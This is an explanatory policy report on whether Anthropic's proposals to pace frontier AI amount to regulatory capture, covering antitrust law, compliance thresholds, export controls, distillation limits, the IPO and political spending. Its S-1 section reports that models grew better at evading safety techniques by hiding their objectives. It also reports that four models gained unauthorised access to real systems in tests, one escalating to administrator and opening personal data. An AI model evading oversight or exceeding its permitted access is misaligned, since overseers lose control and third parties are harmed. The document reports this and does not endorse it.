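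The experts disagreed about how the law should treat safety. One accepted the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to competition, but opposed a general exemption because industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. Engineers in that case had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the defence. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to make a similar argument.

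These answers weaken the case for a waiver, but they don't show that Amodei asked for it in bad faith. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request "a ruse". But a company planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to publish its plan and ask the government to attend the meetings.

One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers' own incentives would not keep the public safe. Amodei moves toward that position in his November essay. If the law made every leading developer wait, the companies would not need to agree on anything, and the subscribers would have little basis for a Sherman Act claim. But the capture charge would return, because Congress would have given the companies a restraint they could not safely arrange themselves. The Civil Aeronautics Board did something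 similar for the airlines when it kept out new competitors.

### Who would gain from an equal slowdown

Sacks combined the two charges within a week of the first essay. He told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR, which Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

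The conservative columnist Erick Erickson took up the argument in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He wrote that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits but startups cannot, and he faulted Amodei for leaving out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more. The second point now looks weak, since Anthropic had put liability at the core of its 2024 proposal and Amodei defended it in November. Erickson also disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had written nearly all of the column and had concluded that the events looked like a campaign for regulatory capture, though a chatbot's opinion adds little to the evidence it was given.

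Erickson's argument about Meta is stronger. He says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the gap will close unless Washington preserves it. If a rival is four months behind Anthropic and both companies slow to half speed, the rival will need eight months to reach Anthropic's present level. If it had been gaining on Anthropic, it will also take twice as long to catch up. The ranking stays the same, but the leader has the best product to sell for longer.

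Anthropic was probably that leader. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing its stock market listing when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that careful companies should not lose to careless ones, but a plan that preserves every company's position would still preserve Anthropic's.

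If all the companies slowed down, trailing companies would save money as well as the leader, which may be one reason they would join. Musk, who had endorsed Sacks's accusation in 2025, responded favourably to the essay, even though an equal slowdown would make it harder for his company to catch up. The products customers pay for would improve less, but they might be safer.

The waiting period might also hurt the leader more than its rivals, because the company with the best model has the most to lose by not using it for research. The effect depends largely on whether Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than those of a company's own previous model or of the best model in the industry. Every company would wait under the first reading, while under the second only the company moving ahead would wait and the others could catch up. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies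 to models that advance the frontier, which fits the second reading.

A private pact among the four defendants would most benefit companies outside it, because Meta and Chinese developers could catch up while the members held back. A federal law could bind Meta but not Chinese companies, which Amodei would try to slow by keeping export controls on chips. Anthropic's lead would therefore be safest if a law slowed all its large American rivals equally and export controls slowed its Chinese ones, and least safe if Anthropic held back alone.

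### A slowdown of days or weeks

Other critics think the proposed slowdown is far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants Anthropic to stop. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer control it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them.

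Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was more welcoming but wanted the proposal to go much further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimated how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay it by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are midpoints of very uncertain ranges.

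If Lifland is roughly right, Anthropic's own measures have deprived its customers of very little progress, so they look like a weak way to restrict output, and they have also added very little safety. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, which the American lead over China is too short to allow. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

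Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Anthropic could immediately adopt a 90-day wait on its own without an antitrust waiver, because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements and not a company's independent decision to slow down. But it would risk losing its lead.

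## Who bears the cost of the rules

A company can profit from a rule that it has to obey if the rule hurts its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when this strategy is profitable. The claim that Anthropic's preferred rules would hurt its rivals more than Anthropic depends on that argument and on which developers the rules cover.

### How a costly rule can pay

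Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A firm that does this loses money immediately and may never earn it back. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they soon produce less, and it can charge more or take their customers even if none of them goes out of business. Government regulation is one way to raise those costs. For example, a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm that wanted it.

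Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by ΔMC, and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The rivals cut production, and the market price rises by a fraction k of ΔMC. This fraction is larger when customers find it hard to do without the product. The dominant firm comes out ahead if

k × ΔMC > ΔAC

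If a rule costs rivals $2 a unit and the dominant firm 50 cents, and the price rises by $1, half of the rivals' added cost, the dominant firm earns 50 cents more on every unit.

A simpler sum shows how little business a company must win to recover the cost of a rule. The break-even share of the market is

s = C / (M × m)

where C is the company's yearly compliance cost, M is the market's yearly revenue and m is the profit margin on the extra sales. As an illustration with invented figures, take a compliance cost of $10 million, a market of $100 billion and a margin of 50 percent. The company breaks even if it gains 0.02 percent of the market, or $20 million in sales.

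This is weak evidence of capture, even though it makes capture look very cheap, because almost any regulation would pass such an easy test. Nobody could detect a shift of 0.02 percent in a fast-growing market, let alone trace it to a law. If the rule instead delayed one of the company's products and the company lost 0.02 percent of the market as a result, its total loss would double.

The formula also leaves out where the new customers come from. A rule that burdens every developer equally gives customers no reason to switch, so the extra share must come from rivals that the rule burdens more. Those rivals' customers must also choose Anthropic over OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic won only a quarter of them, those rivals would have to lose $80 million in sales for Anthropic to break even.

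Most compliance costs in AI are also fixed, unlike those in Salop and Scheffman's main model. A safety framework costs about the same to write whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it adds little to the cost of serving one more customer and gives companies little reason to raise prices. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* extends the theory to such costs. A fixed cost hurts competition mainly when it drives firms out of the market or stops them from entering, so the treatment of newcomers is especially important.

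### Which developers the rules cover

Legislators have used three measures to decide who must comply: the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that computing power, and the developer's revenue or spending.

| Law or proposal | Models covered | Further test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed and vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | None |
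| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
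| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Licensed evaluators only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

The revenue tests have made the state laws easier on newcomers. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (California Assembly, 2025). Legislators later raised it to $500 million to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York adopted the same figure in amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The higher figure spared companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million the heaviest duties, and these are the growing rivals that a firm seeking entry barriers would want to burden.

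The heaviest duties most clearly fall on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A startup that builds its product on someone else's model is exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law does not count companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build on models that others developed. Most companies that train their own models are also exempt, because few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the cost of such a run at about $100 million and found fewer than ten developers that had passed even 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

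A startup that has raised billions from investors but has little to sell falls between these groups. If it trains a large enough model, it has some duties under SB 53 but escapes the heaviest ones until its revenue grows. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully once it spent $1 billion a year on AI research. This is the best evidence of entry-barrier capture in the thresholds, because well-funded newcomers are the most likely to challenge the leaders. But a company with that budget can afford an evaluator, and its models could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

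A fixed compute threshold will also cover more models as computing power gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, though one company may release many of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but only the legislature can change them.

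### Do the thresholds reach Anthropic?

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Most of Anthropic's new models may therefore fall below the threshold in the California law that the company endorsed.

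The method of counting operations does not seem to change this. SB 53 adds up the computing power from initial training and from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers (JD Supra, *California SB 53*). Kaplan's figure also includes those later stages, according to a clarification on X relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company. Kaplan said "most" models, and a commenter in the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the threshold. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But some duties apply to each model separately. Anthropic would not have to publish a report under SB 53 when it released a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model were better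 than anything its competitors sold. It already publishes safety reports on its models, but reports on those below the threshold would be voluntary.

An accuser could say that Anthropic raised rivals' costs by backing a threshold that exempts its own efficient models but covers rival models that need more computing power for the same result. But nobody has shown that Anthropic foresaw this effect when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and nine months later it proposed a threshold ten times lower, which would cover more of its own models. Kaplan also volunteered the information, in a post about how to measure AI progress.

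The same loophole helps Anthropic's smaller competitors, since anyone who finds a more efficient method can stay below the threshold, so closing it could hurt them. Kaplan prefers to judge a finished model by its abilities, by how well it can evade monitoring, and by how much AI contributes to building new AI. Radar Digital gives some of his evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A law based on abilities would cover Anthropic's efficient models, but also those of a small company with a clever training method. Legislators could exempt the small company by keeping a revenue test, but then a dangerous model it built would go unregulated. Newsom raised a version of this problem when he vetoed SB 1047.

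### What compliance costs

Few estimates of compliance costs have been published, and most concern other rules. AEI looked at a proposed federal rule that would have made AI developers report to the Commerce Department. Officials expected compliance to take a company 333 hours in the first year. AEI asked three chatbots for estimates and got 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. It concluded that officials tend to underestimate such costs, though chatbot estimates are weak evidence for that. Even at 1,140 hours and an assumed $300 an hour, the work would cost $342,000, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

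Estimates for the European Union's AI Act are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate of compliance costs of up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The European law also regulates many specific uses of AI, so these figures are a poor guide to the American laws on frontier models. They do show why a small company might fear a law that covered everybody, since €400,000 could ruin a ten-person startup but would be a negligible expense for Anthropic.

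Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the $10 million in the earlier illustration would cover a little over two hours of Anthropic's spending. OpenAI, Google and Meta operate on a similar scale, so paperwork alone can do little to slow them.

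Penalties are also small. New York's amendments cut the maximum by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. A large rival that found the law burdensome could treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Small fines therefore make the existing transparency laws a poor way to hurt competitors, and may also make them poor protection for the public. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI models' hack of July 2026.

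The costs may soon grow. In November 2026, California Governor Newsom's office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Mandatory testing

Outside testing could more plausibly give large companies an advantage than paperwork could. It costs more, takes time, and could end with a court or an agency blocking a model. A testing bill of $10 million a year would be 2 percent of revenue for a company whose annual revenue had just passed $500 million, and 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion. The smaller company would also have less money to cover its expenses while it waited for a result.

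Anthropic might gain on large rivals too, because a law adds costs only where it requires more than a company already does. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities and has promised to admit embedded evaluators, so a law that required both would cost it relatively little. A competitor that had neglected safety would have to hire staff, change its procedures and perhaps postpone a release. This fits Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that costs its sponsor almost nothing.

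Anthropic's large rivals can easily pay for testing, which weakens the argument. They would lose much only if testing delayed their models or found them unsafe, and Anthropic runs the same risk. As a leading developer, it would often be the first to submit a model with new and worrying abilities. An accuser would have a stronger case if the rules copied Anthropic's methods so closely that other sound methods failed, or if evaluators were friendlier to Anthropic than to its rivals. Sacks made a similar complaint about evaluators when he denied that METR was independent of Anthropic.

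Anthropic argues on safety grounds that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. The break-even sum does not include the benefit of preventing such harm. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that customers can be better off at a higher price if the product improves enough, but people who never buy an AI model may gain the most from stopping a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

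### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, compete with Anthropic on price because any hosting company can offer them for little more than the cost of running them. A rule that stopped their release would remove a rival product altogether, not just raise its costs. If open models served 2 percent of the illustrative $100 billion market and Anthropic won a quarter of their users, it would gain 0.5 percent of the market, 25 times its break-even share.

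Some requirements in Anthropic's proposals are much harder for open-weight developers to meet, although the proposals do not single out open-weight models. Amodei's June 2026 essay asks for strong security standards to protect the weights of advanced models. A company that sells access to its model can comply by securing its servers, but a company that publishes the weights cannot. He also wants the government to be able to reverse a release. Anthropic could switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Unless lawmakers wrote separate rules for open models, regulators might feel they had to be stricter with them before release.

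Users who have a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take it back. This creates the burden on open-weight developers, and it is also the security reason for the rules. That reason is strong for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but much weaker for one whose abilities are already widely available. LeCun's accusation would therefore be most convincing against a law that restricted ordinary open models, and least convincing against one that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities. Compute and revenue thresholds exempt many small open-weight developers, though Meta could fall under Anthropic's research-spending test even if it gave every model away.

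### Chip export controls

Controls on the export of advanced chips to China fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than any safety law does. They restrict something Chinese developers need and impose almost no compliance cost on Anthropic, so its break-even share is close to zero. Nvidia loses sales to China. American AI companies may gain from both weaker Chinese competition and access to chips that Chinese buyers would otherwise have bought. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That gap is large, but one site cannot represent a whole country, and export controls are only one possible cause.

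Anthropic wants the controls because it believes advanced AI could give an authoritarian government enormous power. Amodei writes of surveillance systems that could work out the intimate details of every citizen's life, and of drone armies that would obey orders human soldiers might refuse. He also sees American technological leadership as a matter of national security. These are serious arguments, and the US government had accepted similar ones before Anthropic had much to protect. It imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released Claude, so Anthropic can at most have helped to keep or tighten a policy that others began.

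The controls also benefit every American developer, so they don't help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, its closest rivals. They help most against cheap Chinese open-weight models.

Kaplan's disclosure makes the controls look less effective. If companies can train strong models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Chinese developers with limited supplies of chips may be able to do it too. backslashN drew a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. Chips would still matter, because developers need them to run experiments and serve customers.

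### Limits on distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It might send Claude many questions and train a new model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of Claude's abilities for a fraction of what Anthropic spent to develop them. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is only about distilling a rival's model without permission.

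Nathan Lambert, a researcher known for his work on open models, calls limits on distillation regulatory capture. The economic case for his view is strong. A ban would cost Anthropic almost nothing, since it has little need to copy weaker models. But it would take a cheap method away from developers trying to catch up, including American startups and university researchers as well as Chinese companies. AI developers have also trained their models on vast amounts of text that other people wrote, often without asking, which makes it awkward for them to object when others train on their models' outputs.

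Anthropic gives two security reasons. The first is that a copied model may keep dangerous abilities but lose the safeguards that Anthropic trained into the original. The second is that distillation weakens export controls, because a developer with few chips can benefit from someone else's computing power. The first reason applies to careless copiers of any nationality, but only if the original model has dangerous abilities. The second applies only to developers in countries that the controls cover.

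Neither reason would justify banning all distillation. A law against using fake accounts to copy the most capable models on a large scale would address most of the danger without restricting ordinary research. If Anthropic pressed for a wider law that also stopped American startups from learning from models they had paid to use, security concerns would explain little of the added restriction, and Lambert's charge would be hard to answer.

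## Revenue, Gulf investors and the stock market listing

A favourable rule is worth more to Anthropic as its business grows. Its sales grew more than 500-fold between January 2024 and May 2026, and in November 2026 it completed a stock market listing that valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

### Growth since 2023

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which projects a full year's sales from a shorter period. Anthropic's was about $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment site inter.capital, and $4 billion in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By May 2026 it had reached $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which draws on filings and company statements.

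| Date | Annualised revenue | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About $87 million | About $4 billion (May 2023) |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | $61.5 billion (March 2025) |
| September 2025 | More than $5 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | About $67 billion, from third-quarter sales | About $1.5 trillion |

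The last revenue figure is four times the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in from July to September 2026. Revenue in those months was 45 percent higher than in the previous three, growth that Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. He thought customers had disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's had improved.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, gives the expected range as $70 to $78. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, says the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed the next day at $88.91, about 7 percent above the offer price.

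According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale. All seven private buyers were technology companies, and five, including Google and Nvidia, already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, more than 13 times its annualised revenue, with nearly all of it going to computing power and infrastructure. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. A company with such bills has a strong reason to dislike rules that delay its products and to welcome rules that hold back cheaper competing products. This gives Anthropic a motive for either kind of capture,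 but nearly every other large AI developer has it too.

### Who pays, and which rules would affect them

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on them. Outside audits might help it sell to them, since a bank or hospital that has to justify its choice of supplier might prefer an independently evaluated model. But if the law required audits of every large developer, Google and OpenAI could offer the same reassurance, and Anthropic's reputation for safety would give it less of an advantage. A rule that delayed only Anthropic's models would hurt it badly, because businesses can switch suppliers, as the weak third quarter suggests.

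Programming is a large part of this business, and Compton attributes much of investors' enthusiasm to demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. This revenue is especially exposed to rules about cyberattacks, because a model that is good at fixing software also tends to be good at breaking into it. Limits on distillation and open-weight models would help Anthropic, since it could lose customers to cheap copies of Claude's programming skills.

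Sudden government orders are another danger. After the administration intervened against two Anthropic models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected it and predicted another intervention within weeks. A developer facing such orders might want a clear federal law just because it would be more predictable, even if it did nothing to hinder rivals.

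Amazon and Google sell Claude to their cloud customers and supply Anthropic with computing power. After the offering, they owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of its stock. Anthropic acknowledges in its stock market filing that these ties could attract antitrust action. The ties also give it a reason to care about rules for cloud companies. In 2024 it asked California to drop identity checks on large buyers of computing power. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the case of critics who connect that request to Amazon's interests. No document shows that Amazon asked for it.

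Google's relationship with Anthropic complicates the theory that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs. A rule that hurt Google's Gemini models might win Anthropic some customers, but it would also hurt a company that supplies and finances Anthropic.

### The Gulf investors

Before the listing, Anthropic depended on private investors for the money to train its models. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. But an affiliate of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares, which carried no voting rights.

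In July 2025, Amodei told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes him admitting that this would probably enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". But he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

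His main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* reports that the company planned to accept only narrow, purely financial investments to limit the investors' influence over its technology.

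Amodei was easy to accuse of inconsistency. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* cited his earlier argument that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Futurism made the charge in its headline, *So Much for Ethical AI*. Amodei was also pressing Washington to keep advanced chips away from authoritarian governments.

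Amodei had expected the charge and answered it in the memo. He argued that a company can consistently want a rule against something and still reluctantly do it once the rule has failed and its competitors are doing it. He also argued that taking Gulf money is less risky than building data centres in the Gulf. A government could seize a huge data centre on its territory or use it to build dangerous AI, whereas a shareholder without control gets only a share of the profits. He conceded that the hope of further investment might give the Gulf states some soft power over Anthropic.

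The distinction between money and hardware is a good one, and it answers much of the criticism about export controls. The argument about competitors is weaker because it has no obvious limit. If Anthropic may drop any restraint that its rivals do not share, its least careful rival sets its standards, which is nearly the opposite of the Race to the Top.

Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion funding round of September 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, in which the Qatari fund also took part. Anthropic's announcements did not include the size or terms of either fund's investment, so outsiders cannot check whether the company kept to the narrow terms it had planned. Any soft power the funds gained has probably faded since, given that Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand even before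 it sold shares to the public, by Mowshowitz's calculation.

The memo is one of the few internal Anthropic documents to become public, so it is unusually good evidence of motive. In it, Amodei justified taking Gulf money with the same argument he uses for building AI at all, that a careful company must stay at the frontier. He gave employees in private the same reason he gives the public, which is evidence that he believes it. The memo also shows how much he can excuse with this argument, because staying at the frontier is both Anthropic's safety strategy and the source of its revenue.

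### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The full sentence, which Lansing quotes, is more guarded. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, about what sufficiently advanced systems could do without appropriate safeguards. It doesn't say there whether it shares them or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Amodei has been much more direct in public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

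Other passages are more specific:

- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models.
- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
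- Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.
- The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

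Investors and the public therefore heard about broadly the same dangers, but in very different tones. The difference in tone is weaker evidence of fear-mongering than omitting the dangers from the filing would have been.

### What it told them about regulation

Anthropic also told investors that it had advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that it would probably continue to do so. In another passage, it said that the measures it wanted for AI-accelerated AI research would apply to Anthropic and could affect how and when it released new models. It did not quantify these effects in either passage.

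The first statement would be misleading if Anthropic expected its proposals to burden rivals more than itself, although the statement is only that such rules *could* slow the company. A list of risks is meant for bad news, so a company that expected a rule to help it would have no reason to say so there. The absence of such a claim therefore proves little.

Anthropic gives another reason for wanting rules that apply to everyone. It says regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny and might treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors". A transparency law would reduce that disadvantage by requiring those competitors to disclose too.

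*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned of "political backlash" over its views. The company said officials might investigate it or enforce rules against it more harshly than against its rivals, but it didn't promise investors that it would tone down its public statements.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's core business plan in the filing was to use AI to build better AI, which the company said it had to achieve or lose to its rivals. Five weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast companies could do this. A limit that bound only Anthropic would threaten its central plan, so Anthropic has a business reason to want its rivals bound too.

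### How much weight the filing deserves

The State of AI, an industry website, argues that talk of existential risk had long had little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors and attract employees. But mistakes in a prospectus can be expensive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over an important falsehood or omission in the registration statement without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

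However, the same law encourages companies to warn about almost everything. Investors whose shares fall can sue over a danger the company left out, but they have little reason to sue because it listed one that never arrived. Courts are also more forgiving of optimistic statements that come with specific warnings. Lawyers therefore copy risks from earlier filings and add new ones freely, and Mowshowitz describes most of any S-1 as repetitive boilerplate.

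So a warning that something "could" happen is poor evidence that the company expects it. Statements about past events deserve more weight, because a court could establish whether Anthropic had invented the four incidents or hidden a fifth, but nobody could show that a sentence about possible extinction was false. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's models have behaved dangerously in tests, but much weaker evidence of how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is.

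A prospectus also has a narrow purpose, which is to inform investors about the value of a stock. This partly explains why Anthropic's passages on extinction are muted. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length about risks to shareholders but said little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The warnings did not deter many buyers, given that the shares sold above their expected range.

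### The Trust after the listing

Shareholders usually press a listed company to grow faster. Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to do this, because the founders keep a narrow majority of the general vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general vote.

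The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power comes from its say over most of the board seats. A board majority can replace a chief executive or delay a product, so the Trust could in principle change the company's course through the directors it chooses. Public shareholders cannot choose the trustees. The sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit.

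The Trust cannot run the company, and the founders and employees together can overrule it. Its special stock lets it elect directors but gives it no vote on other shareholder matters and no share of the profits. The directors it elects must balance profit with the public good, as in any public benefit corporation, and they need not do what the trustees want. Members of the public cannot sue if the directors balance the two badly, because Delaware law reserves such suits for shareholders with a large enough stake.

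Mowshowitz expects the Trust to take charge only after enough founders have left, and thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. The trustees would not need specialist knowledge to stop an obvious abuse, but they might struggle to judge whether a new model was safe to release or whether a draft bill was too weak.

For now, the founders can ignore shareholders who want Anthropic to stop asking for regulation or to seek rules that would hurt competitors, so they can't easily blame investors for the company's lobbying.

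## Political spending on both sides

In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit group that campaigns for AI regulation. On the other side, the president of OpenAI, his wife and two venture capitalists gave $75 million to Leading the Future, a network that supports replacing state AI rules with light federal ones. The two camps fought over congressional seats until the midterm elections of November 2026.

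### Who has to name donors

A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A non-profit advocacy group, or 501(c)(4), can keep its donors secret. NOTUS explains that these groups can run "issue ads" that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised.

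A non-profit can also give money to a super PAC. The super PAC then names the non-profit as its donor, and the people who supplied the money stay anonymous. Both AI networks include a non-profit of this kind.

### Leading the Future

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, describes the network's chief aim as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centres in October 2026. The network's non-profit is Build American AI.

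Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the lead committee $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half the following February. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four people supplied nearly everything the committee raised. OpenAI is not a listed donor.

The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, including money raised by affiliates and non-profits. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) found $50.1 million in that year's FEC filings. In April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

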